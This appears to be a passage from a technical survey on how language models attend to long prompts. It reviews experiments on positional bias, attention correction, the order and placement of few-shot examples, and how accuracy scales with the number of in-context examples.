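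These experiments show that a mixture of training demands is enough to produce the U-shaped curve in a small network. They don't show that ordinary text has this mixture, or that it explains the curve in a model trained on trillions of words. If it does explain the curve in such a model, developers can train away the weakness in the middle, which would fit Queen and Zou's finding that the effect has largely disappeared from newer models at the original lengths.

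### Correcting the weights at run time

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, changed the attention weights themselves while a model was answering. They used the question-answering task of Liu and colleagues with 20 passages and Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. On average, passages at the start and end received more weight than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled them. They assumed that the weight on a passage *x* at position *k* is a simple sum:

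$$\text{Attn}(x, k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon$$

Here rel is the relevance of the passage, bias is the advantage of its position, and ε is noise. The method estimates the bias by putting the same uninformative dummy passage at each position and recording its weight, then subtracts that weight from the real passage's weight. Suppose the first passage has a weight of 0.09 and a dummy there has 0.08, while the tenth has 0.05 and a dummy there has 0.02. The corrected values are 0.01 and 0.03, so the tenth passage now ranks higher. The method then rescales the weights inside the model so that passages with higher corrected values get more attention, keeping the total the same.

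When the right passage was in the middle, it was among the three with the highest raw weights 21% of the time, compared with 15% if three of the 20 were picked at random. After the correction, it was among the top three 68% of the time, so the weights did contain information about relevance that the positional bias had masked. Using the rescaled weights raised the accuracy of the two models tested by 6 to 15 points for answers in the middle.

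Nothing in the prompt changed, so the gain is good evidence that attention weights affect the answers on this task. It is weaker evidence that positional bias was the whole problem, because the rescaling also concentrates attention on the passage that looks most relevant, which could help even a model with no bias. Hsieh and colleagues left the root cause open and named the training text, the architecture and the optimisation process as candidates. The method is now of interest mainly as evidence about cause, since it needs an extra run of the model for each position and was tested on models with windows of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

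Another correction reorders the text without changing the weights. Attention sorting, a method from 2023, records how much attention each document receives, moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and repeats this several times. If positional bias were the only reason for repeating it, one round with corrected weights should do as well as five. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this. An automated research system called FARS designed and ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and the human authors reviewed it.

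The system estimated the bias from the documents in each prompt that received little attention, which are probably irrelevant. The experiment used 600 questions per model, each with about 28,000 tokens of documents. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No sorting | One sort | One corrected sort | Five sorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
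| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

In the first model, a single uncorrected sort already put the right document within about one place of the end, so a correction could improve it very little. In the second model, which strongly favours recent text, the correction helped but closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. Even that result is probably inflated, because Tang and colleagues chose the settings for the corrected sort on the same questions they used to score it.

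The result counts against the idea that a trained model's attention is relevance plus a fixed bias that one subtraction can remove. A relevant document far from the end may receive so little attention that its relevance has almost no effect, and each round of sorting moves it closer to the end and lets the model assess it again. Nobody has tested that explanation, and a better estimate of the bias might close more of the gap. Both models are also from the Llama 2 generation.

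### Reordering documents and examples

Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, tested a reordering method on both documents and worked examples. In ten open models with up to 13 billion parameters, items at the start and end of a list received more attention from the query than those in the middle, a pattern they call the attention basin. When they removed the punctuation, capital letters and headings such as "Document [1]" from a prompt with 20 documents, the basin disappeared, although the documents still followed one another. Distance from the query alone therefore can't produce the basin. The models seem to attend more to the edges of text they can recognise as a list, and a block of labelled examples also has such edges.

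Their method, AttnRank, uses the basin instead of removing it:

1. Run the model on about 400 sample prompts, record how much attention the query gives to each position in the list in the shallowest layer, and average the results. This has to happen only once per model.
2. For each new query, retrieve the items and rank them by their similarity to the query.
3. Put the most similar item in the position with the most attention, the second most similar in the position with the next most, and so on.

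If five positions had average weights of 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.35, the best item would go last, the second best first, and the worst in the middle.

In the few-shot test, Code Llama, a code-writing model, had to turn a customer's conversation about hotels or restaurants into a database query. A search program chose the examples. An answer counted as correct only if it got every detail of the customer's requests right. The scores are averages over two versions of the dataset.

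| Order of the examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 45.62 |
| Most similar first | 46.36 |
| Most similar at both ends | 46.79 |
| Most similar last | 46.92 |
| AttnRank | 47.20 |

AttnRank scored 1.58 points higher than a random order but only 0.28 points higher than the simple rule of putting the most similar example last, a difference of about one correct answer in 360. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, it beat that rule by 1.2 and 0.2 points, averaged over ten models.

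These gains are weak evidence that attention is the cause, because reordering changes an item's distance from the query and what comes before it as well as the attention it receives. Yi and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for orders in which the relevant documents received the most attention, but any of these changes could be responsible. The attention measurements help explain why the gains were small. AttnRank raised the average weight on relevant documents by about 6% compared with a random order, and placing the most similar documents last raised it by about 5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from putting the best material close to the query.

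### Training a model to attend to content

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSFT*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning keeps the problem going because a model that puts most of its attention on the first few tokens during training gets a weak signal about the rest of the text, and so never learns to use it. Their method, FocuSFT, begins each training step with two quick learning steps on the current sample, which change only a small set of temporary weights. With these in place, the model processes the sample again and updates its permanent weights. The method then discards the temporary weights. Prompt tokens can attend to each other in both directions throughout training, but the normal causal mask applies when the finished model is in use.

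One experiment compared standard fine-tuning with FocuSFT by training Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 tool-use conversations, none longer than 4,096 tokens. During standard fine-tuning, 30.1% of the attention from the model's responses went to the first five tokens and 13.5% went to the content of the prompts and tool results. During FocuSFT, the share going to the first five tokens fell to 0.06% and the share going to that content rose to 41.4%. These percentages come from one sample.

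Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 81.1% on a test that asks a model to find the most common words in a text of 16,000 tokens, and from 15.6% to 19.4% on graduate-level science questions with tool use. The most informative results come from BABILong, a set of reasoning questions about facts scattered through a long text, because Pei and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on it.

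| Training method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary weights only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

The table doesn't support the conclusion that moving attention from the sink to the content produced the gains. Pei and colleagues credit two-way attention with removing the sink, but two-way attention alone lowered accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the temporary weights under the normal causal mask, which encourages sinks. The attention figures also compare two kinds of training under different masks, so they don't show where the finished model attends when it answers a question. To test whether the shift in attention explains the gains, an experimenter would have to measure attention to the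 content in all four versions under the causal mask and check whether it rises with accuracy.

The gains also depended on the kind of question. At 16,000 tokens, FocuSFT raised accuracy by 30 points on questions about the order of events but lowered it by 5 on questions that need a single fact. FocuSFT improved the model at every length tested but did not make it less sensitive to length. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 42 points with FocuSFT and by 37 with standard fine-tuning.

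## Experiments on the order and placement of examples

Prompt writers usually can't retrain the model or rescale its attention, but they can choose the order of the examples and where to put the set in the prompt. Researchers test these choices separately, by shuffling the examples or by moving the whole set.

### Four examples in 24 orders

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, drew ten sets of four examples from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They ran the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on all 24 orders of each set. Half of the test sentences were positive, so guessing would score about 50%. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With two examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

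Much of this swing came from recency bias, the model's tendency to favour labels near the end of the prompt. After two positive examples followed by two negative ones, the model answered "negative" far too often. After three positive examples followed by one negative one, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. The last example in that prompt outweighed the three before it, even though Zhao and colleagues also found that the model favours whichever label appears most often. Recency bias also appeared on a task without fixed labels, completing facts such as a person's birthplace. The model overpredicted the answers of the first, second, third and fourth examples by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points respectively.

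The orders that work well vary from model to model, so recency bias can't be the whole explanation. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter one. The accuracy rankings of the 24 orders for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. Rankings of the six possible label patterns, such as two positives followed by two negatives, looked just as unrelated. If all the models had the same bias towards the last label, the rankings should have been much more similar.

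In Lu and colleagues' tests, larger models' results varied less with example order, though not on every task, and adding examples did not reliably reduce the variation. With most of the bad prompts, the model gave almost every input the same label.

### Correcting the lean

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures how far a particular prompt tilts the model and then removes the tilt:

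1. Keep the examples in their order, but replace the query with text that has no content, such as "N/A". Record the probability of each label. In one prompt, the model gave "positive" 61.8% and "negative" 38.2%, although "N/A" is neither.
2. Put the real query back and record the probabilities again.
3. Divide each probability from step 2 by the matching one from step 1, and choose the label with the larger result.

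Suppose the model gives a real review a 60% probability of "positive" and a 40% probability of "negative". Dividing these by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the answer changes to "negative". The method works when the order of the examples has shifted the dividing line between labels but the model still ranks the reviews correctly. This happened with one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, where the model reached 94% accuracy once they required a probability of at least 0.68 for "positive".

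With four examples per prompt, calibration raised the small GPT-3's average accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3 gained less than a point on SST-2 because it already scored 93.6%, but its accuracy on a news-topic task rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. Lu and colleagues confirmed that calibration raises average accuracy, but found that accuracy still varied widely between orders. Calibration can't help when a bad order makes the model rank the reviews wrongly.

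Lu and colleagues proposed a way to choose a better order for the examples. They had the model write new inputs in the style of the examples and label those inputs under each order, then kept the order that spread the model's answers most evenly over the labels. This raised accuracy by an average of 13%, in relative terms, over eleven classification tasks. The method needs no extra labelled data, but it assumes that the true labels are roughly balanced, which would be wrong for a task such as spotting rare fraud.

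Calibration has worked less well in later tests. Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) gave small models eight examples that all had the same label, which made them answer almost every query with that label. After calibration, their accuracy at telling dogs from cats was still 40 points below what they reached with balanced examples. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*) found that calibration also failed to make Qwen3-8B's answers more stable when they reversed the numbering of the labels.

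### Order in newer models

Order still affects newer models, but the typical swing is much smaller than the most extreme results from 2021. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Order Matters*, 2025) tested fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. For each task, they built ten sets of 8 to 28 examples and ran each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 points when they changed the order and 2.3 points when they changed the examples. With a standard deviation of 2 points, ten orders would typically span about 6 points from worst to best, compared with 39 points in Zhao and colleagues' most extreme case.

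Some of those 2 points are probably due to chance. Li and colleagues scored each prompt on 500 questions. Suppose two orders are equally good in general, but switching between them changes whether 50 of the answers are right. Their scores would typically differ by about 7 answers, or 1.4 points. Still, some orders seem to be better. When the researchers chose the best of up to 128 orders on a separate set of questions, that order came close to the best possible score on the test questions and well above the average. The advantage did not carry over to other tasks. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another.

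Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested larger commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the newer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Each prompt had 25 examples from SST-5, which grades film reviews on a five-step scale. They compared shuffled examples with examples sorted from most negative to most positive, and the reverse. The answer changed under at least one order for 10% of the 200 test sentences with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18% with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 33% with Llama 4 Maverick.

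These percentages overstate how much an ordinary shuffle matters. In a sorted prompt, the last five examples all have the same grade, and the number of changed answers grows as more orders are compared. Neighbouring grades such as "positive" and "very positive" are also easy to confuse. Some models changed their answers even when the prompt stayed the same. Qwen3.7-Plus changed 13.5% of its answers when the researchers ran one prompt twice with random sampling, and 12% when they changed the order with sampling turned off. Llama 4 Maverick changed only 6% in the repeat run, so order clearly matters for that model. The study measured how often answers changed, not whether they moved towards the last label, so it can't show whether these models still have a recency bias.

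Two studies of smaller models found that the position of an example affects accuracy. Liu gave small models eight examples, seven of which had the wrong label for the query. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% when the one example with the right label came last, and stayed at 0% when it came first. *SMMILE* (Rabow, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 111 medical problems with images, written by eleven doctors and medical students, each with at least two worked examples. For 69 problems, at least one example had the same answer as the query, and the researchers moved it around the list. They tested nine open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Putting a matching example last raised accuracy by up to 71 points, and putting one first lowered it by up to 47.

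Rabow and colleagues describe this as a benefit of placing the most relevant example last. But they defined relevance as having the same answer as the query, so a model that copied the last answer would also score higher. Liu's test has the same weakness because it counted only queries whose correct label matched the moved example's. Both results are strong evidence that the model favors the last answer, but weaker evidence that it learns more from a late example.

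In real use, nobody knows the query's answer in advance, so nobody can deliberately put an example with the same answer last. The closest substitute is to end with the example most similar to the query, which did only slightly better than a random order in AttnRank's few-shot test. If that example has a different answer, the pull toward the last label favors a wrong answer. Some models also have attention heads that counteract this pull, like those Gao and Gao found, so the size of the effect will differ between models.

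### Four places for the same examples

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same examples, in the same order, to different places in the prompt. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, including exam questions, arithmetic and news summaries, using five examples. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou placed the examples at the start or end of each. Of these four positions, only the end of the user's message comes after the query.

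They measured the effect in two ways. Accuracy change is the score with examples in a given position minus the score with no examples. Prediction change is the share of answers that differ from those the model gives when the examples are at the start of the user's message:

$$\Delta_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\text{number of changed answers}}{\text{number of queries}}$$

If moving the examples turns 15 of 100 answers from wrong to right and another 15 from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the prediction change is 30%. The table shows the ten models' average accuracy (%) on three of the tasks.

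| Position of the examples | News topics (AG News) | School science (ARC) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the system prompt | 80.4 | 79.5 | 68.9 |
| End of the system prompt | 80.5 | 81.0 | 69.5 |
| Start of the user's message | 79.6 | 79.7 | 68.7 |
| End of the user's message, after the query | 77.3 | 74.0 | 45.2 |

The table supports the claim that examples work better before the query than after it, but not Cobbina and Zhou's stronger conclusion that they work best on average near the start of the prompt. Scores for the three positions before the query are within 1.5 points of one another, and a statistical test on the exam questions found no reliable difference between them. The position after the query was reliably worse than each of the others. On a fourth task, which has three possible answers, the models averaged 33 to 34% in every position, no better than guessing,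 so that task can't show whether placement matters.

Placing the examples after the query also changed more than 30% of answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, changed up to 45.5% of its answers on news topics, and its accuracy ranged from 76% with the examples at the start of the system prompt to 56% with them after the query.

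Some of the drop in accuracy probably has little to do with how well the models used the examples. Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model scored 93% on the exam questions with the examples just before the query and 5% with them after it. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so a score of 5% suggests that the model was answering the wrong question or writing answers that the scoring program couldn't read. This model alone accounts for about 9 of the 23.5 points between the last two rows of the exam column.

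The largest models varied less. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model scored between 81% and 83% on the exam questions in all four positions. The 70-billion version of Llama 3 most often did best with the examples at the start of the user's message, close to the query. On arithmetic problems, though, it did much better with the examples after the query, scoring 42 on a measure of overlap with the reference answer, against 6 to 12 in the other positions. But the 8-billion version scored about 40 in every position, so the larger model's low scores more likely reflect the form of its answers than its arithmetic.

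In 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tested placement in commercial models, comparing 25 examples before the query with the same examples after it or split around it. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 13.5% of its answers under at least one of the other placements, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 61.5%. Putting all the examples after the query lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 points. A large and fairly recent model can therefore still depend heavily on placement.

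### Why both results can hold

The last example in a set has the strongest influence, but examples placed at the end of the prompt work worst. These findings are compatible because the experiments on order always put the query after the examples, so the last example was late only relative to the others. Moving the whole set after the query changes what the model has already read at each point in the prompt.

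If the examples come first in the sample prompt about hotel reviews, the prompt ends with the line about the garden and an arrow, and the model's next word is the label for the garden. If the examples come after the query, the prompt ends with "Breakfast ran out before eight -> negative", and the model has to return to the garden, several lines back, while the text closest to the end is the answer to a different question. A recency bias would make this harder, so the bias that strengthens the last example before the query could hurt the model when the examples follow the query. None of these studies tested this directly. One way to test it would be to put the examples after the query and then repeat the query at the end.

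The causal mask is another likely cause. When the query comes first, the model processes it without access to the examples, so only the tokens after the examples can combine the two. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports a similar effect for multiple-choice questions about a passage. Models scored more than 14 points higher when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after. The paper attributes this gap to the mask, which keeps the options from drawing on a passage that comes later.

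Diffusion language models fill in the words of an answer in any order and don't use a causal mask, so they offer a partial check on whether the mask explains the advantage of putting the query last. *Where to Place the Query?* (2026) reports a test on school arithmetic in which putting the query last worked much better than other positions with three to six examples. With eight examples, the best position moved towards the middle and front of the set. An advantage for queries at the end can therefore exist without the mask. Training data may contribute, since models learn from text in which a question usually comes directly before its answer. Cobbina and Zhou suggest that the fixed layouts used to train chat models have a similar effect.

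### How short these prompts are

Wang, Zhou and colleagues used 25 examples from SST-5 in their prompts, which take up roughly 700 tokens, less than a thousandth of a million-token window. Zhao and colleagues used at most 16 examples, and Lu and colleagues' GPT-2 models accepted no more than 1,024 tokens. At these lengths, moving an example from first place to last brings it only a few hundred tokens closer to the query. The results show that order and placement matter in short prompts, but not whether a model would neglect an example 100,000 tokens from the query.

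Cobbina and Zhou ran one longer test, in which six models summarised book chapters using prompts of about 23,000 tokens that included five examples. Three of the models, Qwen's 7-billion and 72-billion versions and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, did best with the examples after the chapter, while the other three did best with them before it. This could mean that the advantage of placing examples first weakens in longer prompts, but the evidence is thin. All the scores for overlap with the reference summaries were below 0.19 out of 1. The paper also gives the context window as 1,000 tokens, which is too small for these prompts, so it is unclear how much of the text the models received.

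## Experiments on the number of examples

A million-token context window can hold thousands of examples instead of five or 25. Researchers test whether the extra examples help by increasing the number in steps and recording the score at each one. Scores usually climb, then level off, and in some experiments they fall. They could level off because the model makes little use of the earliest examples or because the later ones are redundant.

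### Gains from hundreds of examples

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher with hundreds of examples than with a handful, both on classification and on tasks that need longer answers. On some tasks, including translation, the long lists of examples worked about as well as fine-tuning.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* that on six of Agarwal and colleagues' eleven benchmarks, the best number of examples was smaller than the largest number tested. This is weaker evidence that adding examples hurts performance than it sounds, because once performance levels off, chance decides which of the later counts scores best. The largest count scored best on five benchmarks, whereas chance alone would put it first on about two of the eleven if performance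 were completely flat across six counts.

In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested open models of about 7 billion parameters with up to 2,000 examples. The models included versions of Llama 2 with context windows extended to 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. Five of the six datasets are classification tasks, such as identifying what a bank customer wants, with between 6 and 151 possible labels. On these five, increasing the number of random examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token model by an average of 36.8 points. The researchers call a model saturated at the smallest number of examples that reaches 95% of its best accuracy. The table gives that number for the 80,000-token model and the corresponding length, calculated from the average size of an example.

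| Dataset | Labels | Examples at saturation | Approximate tokens | Most examples tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 75 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 500 | 11,900 | 2,000 |
| NLU | 68 | 500 | 10,400 | 2,000 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 750 | 20,600 | 1,750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 1,000 | 22,300 | 2,000 |

Accuracy did not drop significantly after these points, so filling the window was unnecessary but harmless. Datasets with more labels generally took longer to saturate, since it takes more examples for every label to appear a few times. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by removing half of the labels at random. Clinic-150 then saturated at 23% of the largest prompt instead of 50%, but TREC-fine saturated slightly later than before, so the number of labels is only part of the explanation.

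They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both released in 2024, between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy levelled off early. Some of the gain before that came from learning the label names, since the models invented fewer labels as the number of examples grew.

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek and colleagues (2024) covered more kinds of task, with 18 datasets for translation, summarising, reasoning and classification. They used Llama 3.1 70B and two Gemini 1.5 models with context windows of one and two million tokens. Scores generally rose with the number of examples, and the method of choosing them came to matter little. The researchers compared choosing 64 examples at random with four other methods, such as taking the examples most similar to the query or the most varied ones. These methods did reliably better than random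 choice in only 18 of 216 comparisons.

Other researchers have found that choosing examples carefully still helps, though less as the number of examples grows. On Banking-77, Bertsch and colleagues found that examples sharing words with the query outperformed random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example and by 4.9 points when it held 1,500. Zhang and colleagues selected one fixed set of examples for all queries, which outperformed a random set at sizes from 4 to 128. The average gain was about 4% on two open models of 70 billion parameters or more and about 2% on five commercial ones.

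### Shuffling, sorting and cutting the links between examples

Models are less sensitive to the order of examples in a long list than in a short one. When Bertsch and colleagues shuffled 1,000 examples, fewer than half as many answers changed as when they shuffled 10. One would expect this if each example had less influence in a longer list. The strong order effects measured with four examples therefore can't be carried over to a thousand.

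Sorting the examples by label made little difference in short lists, but with 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 it lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama by 25.7 points. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that a model needs to process each example together with others that have different labels, and that this works only when the examples are close together.

Another possible explanation is the position of the examples. In a shuffled list of that size, each of the 151 labels has about eight examples, and the one closest to the query is on average about 130 examples, or 2,900 tokens, away. Sorting puts all eight together, so for a typical label, half of the list, or about 13,000 tokens, lies between them and the query. The model would do worse on labels at the front of a sorted list if it used distant text poorly, and would predict the last few labels too often if it had a strong recency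 bias. Accuracy for each label by position in the list would help to separate these explanations, but the study reports only overall accuracy.

Bertsch and colleagues also tested whether examples have to build on one another across the whole prompt. They divided 500 examples from Banking-77 into blocks of 50 and restricted which earlier blocks each block could attend to. The query could still attend to every example.

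| What each block could attend to | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All earlier examples | 80.0 |
| Only itself | 18.7 |
| Itself and the block before it | 51.2 |
| Itself and the first block | 62.2 |
| Itself, the first block and the block before it | 75.1 |
| Itself, the first block and the two blocks before it | 77.5 |

The last pattern removes almost all long-distance links between examples but lowers the score by only 2.5 points, so most of the benefit of a long list doesn't depend on those links. The first block mattered more than the neighbouring one, probably because it served as an attention sink. Losing the sink also ruined predictions in Xiao and colleagues' streaming experiment.

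With the block size fixed at ten or more, adding blocks still raised accuracy substantially. Bertsch and colleagues take this as evidence that the model retrieves relevant examples when it answers, much as it would retrieve a fact, instead of combining all the examples into a better general rule. If so, retrieval experiments are more relevant to long lists of examples.

### Where scores level off and fall

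Bertsch and colleagues' longest lists had 3,000 examples, or about 67,000 tokens. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) used up to about a million tokens, the limit of the two open models they tested. These were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and a version of Llama 3.1 called Nemotron UltraLong, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models translated into and out of Javanese and Sundanese. The prompts contained plain text in those languages, instructions with their answers, or pairs of translated sentences, in amounts that doubled from 128 tokens up to the limit.

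They scored the translations with ChrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1. The added material raised scores by about 0.04 on average, and most of the gain came by the time the prompt reached 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Scores fell once the material filled half or more of the window, and in some of Qwen's set-ups they dropped below the score with no examples.

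The levelling off appears in an average over curves that differ a good deal. Qwen scored best at 131,000 or 262,000 tokens in 13 of its 16 combinations of material and translation direction. With plain text, Nemotron scored best at 2,000 tokens or fewer. Although the two models have the same advertised window, their effective windows differ by a factor of more than 30 when judged by where they scored best. But some of these peaks mean very little. Qwen's best result for English into Javanese with plain text, at 262,000 tokens, was only 0.002 above its score with no added text.

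In an earlier experiment, reported in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen model and its 14-billion-parameter version up to 1,300 solved maths problems. Accuracy dropped sharply in both models beyond about 900 examples, though less in the larger one. Hu and colleagues suggest that so many examples may exceed the model's capacity for attention or interfere with generalisation, but they did not test either idea.

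The limit of 900 examples is hard to apply to other tasks because it may depend on the number of tokens instead of the number of examples. If a solved problem averaged 600 tokens, 900 of them would fill just over half of the million-token window, which is where Salim and colleagues saw scores fall. If the problems were much shorter, the drop would have happened at a much smaller share of the window and would need another explanation.

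Baek and colleagues kept doubling the number of examples, repeating them when a dataset ran out. They found an earlier decline, with scores generally starting to fall once the prompt filled more than 25% of the context window. That would be 32,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 and 500,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The decline was steepest for one-sentence news summaries and for reasoning about dates and about objects that change hands.

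### Six possible causes

At least six causes could make a curve level off or fall, and they would lead to different results if an experimenter changed something besides the number of examples.

| Cause | Effect on the curve | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated information | Levels off but does not fall | Add examples that contain something new |
| Dilution | Falls as more tokens compete for attention | Remove competing tokens while keeping all distances the same |
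| Length itself | Falls even if the added text is good | Pad the prompt with text that adds no information or errors |
| Loss of early text | Levels off, because each new example pushes an old one out of reach | Move the same examples between the start and the end |
| Noisy or distracting examples | Falls as wrong or unhelpful examples accumulate | Change the quality of the examples at a fixed length |
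| Output failures | Falls when the model rambles, breaks the format or answers the wrong question | Inspect the answers, or allow only valid ones |

These causes can overlap. "Length itself" covers anything that gets worse as the number of tokens grows, so an effect of length could still be due to dilution.

Baek and colleagues measured how much of a dataset's variety a random set of examples covers. They represented each example as a point, with similar examples close together, and calculated the volume of the smallest convex shape containing the points. On almost every task, the volume for 64 examples was already more than 80% of that for the full dataset, which suggests that further examples may largely repeat information. The measure is crude because a few unusual examples determine the volume, and an example inside the shape can still teach the model something. But the result fits the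 finding that methods of choosing examples differ less as the list grows.

*From Few to Many* (2025) ranked the examples for three reasoning tasks by how much each seemed to help. A prompt with only the best examples matched or beat a prompt with all of them. When examples are added at random, performance can therefore level off because the later additions are a mixture of useful, redundant and harmful ones.

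However, repetition can't explain why scores would fall, or why the same material keeps helping when a model trains on it. Hu and colleagues compared putting their maths problems in the prompt with fine-tuning on them. Three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 problems. As the amount of data grew, fine-tuning kept improving while the scores from examples in the prompt declined. The larger set evidently still contained something to learn that the models could not get from the prompt.

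Baek and colleagues' repeated examples test the effect of length. A second copy of the same list should not change the answers of a model that reads long prompts perfectly, but scores fell. In shorter prompts, adding 1,500 new examples written by Gemini and filtered for quality raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score over translation, reasoning and classification from 0.574 to 0.601. That gain peaked with less than 3% of the window in use, so it doesn't show whether new examples would also help in a prompt that fills a quarter of the window.

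Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*. They wrote a close variant of each of 318 competition maths problems, with the same method of solution but a different final answer. A model that saw the matching variant as its only example did clearly better than with no examples or with unrelated ones. The researchers then lengthened the prompt by either repeating the variant or adding examples from unrelated problems. With both kinds of padding, accuracy rose at first, then fell below the score with no examples as the prompt kept growing.

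Repeating the variant introduces no errors or irrelevant topics, so noise can't explain that drop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that length alone can push performance below the baseline. Alternatively, dozens of copies of one problem may lead the model to give that problem's answer, which here is always wrong. The padding experiment doesn't rule this out, and another of their experiments makes it plausible.

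In that experiment, Ministral 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, solved competition maths problems with different sets of worked examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Answers that matched an example instead of the query (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5 | – |
| Three ordinary ones | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1 |
| One long, difficult one | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9 |
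| Three long, difficult ones | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3 |

With three long examples in a prompt of only about 11,000 tokens, the model got 73.5% of the problems wrong, and almost nine in ten of those errors were answers to one of the examples. The examples had too much influence, whereas losing early text would have reduced their influence. Going from one long example to three also lengthened the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number of examples or the length confused the model.

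**Noisy examples.** Baek and colleagues made some examples wrong by giving them the outputs of other examples. Scores hardly changed while fewer than a quarter of the examples were wrong and fell noticeably beyond that. They fell most in translation from English into Bemba and Ewe, languages for which the models probably had little else to rely on. Because the length stays almost constant, the test measures the effect of noise separately from that of length. The results suggest that a few bad examples in a large random set are unlikely to explain a steep fall in scores.

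Near the limit of its context window, Qwen wrote much longer translations, which Salim and colleagues take as a sign that it no longer processed the prompt normally. Nemotron's scores also fell, though its outputs lengthened less. Truncating the outputs changed the results very little, so the extra text at the end is not the main reason for the low scores.

Bertsch and colleagues largely avoided such failures by allowing their models to produce only valid labels. For the Llama models, they repeated the experiment without this restriction. Accuracy was lower, but the curves had much the same shape, so invalid answers did not create the plateau on these tasks. This result is of little help in explaining why accuracy fell near the limit in Salim and colleagues' experiment, because Bertsch and colleagues saw no such fall.

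### Attention that the query loses

Dilution usually refers to the shrinking weight on one relevant fact or example. Yuan and colleagues looked at the weight on the query itself. When the model writes its answer, the examples and the query share the same softmax, and the share that goes to the examples is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{examples}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{examples}} e^{s_i} + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{query}} e^{s_j}}$$

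where each *s* is an attention score. The query gets what is left, 1 − λ. Suppose that the query's tokens together add 100 to the denominator and each example adds 2. With 10 examples, the query gets 83% of the attention, with 100 it gets 33%, and with 1,000 only 5%.

Yuan and colleagues argue that this competition is why in-context learning, unlike fine-tuning, does not keep improving with more data. A well-known theoretical comparison equates examples in a prompt with training steps, but it relies on a simplified form of attention without softmax, in which adding examples does not change the query's contribution.

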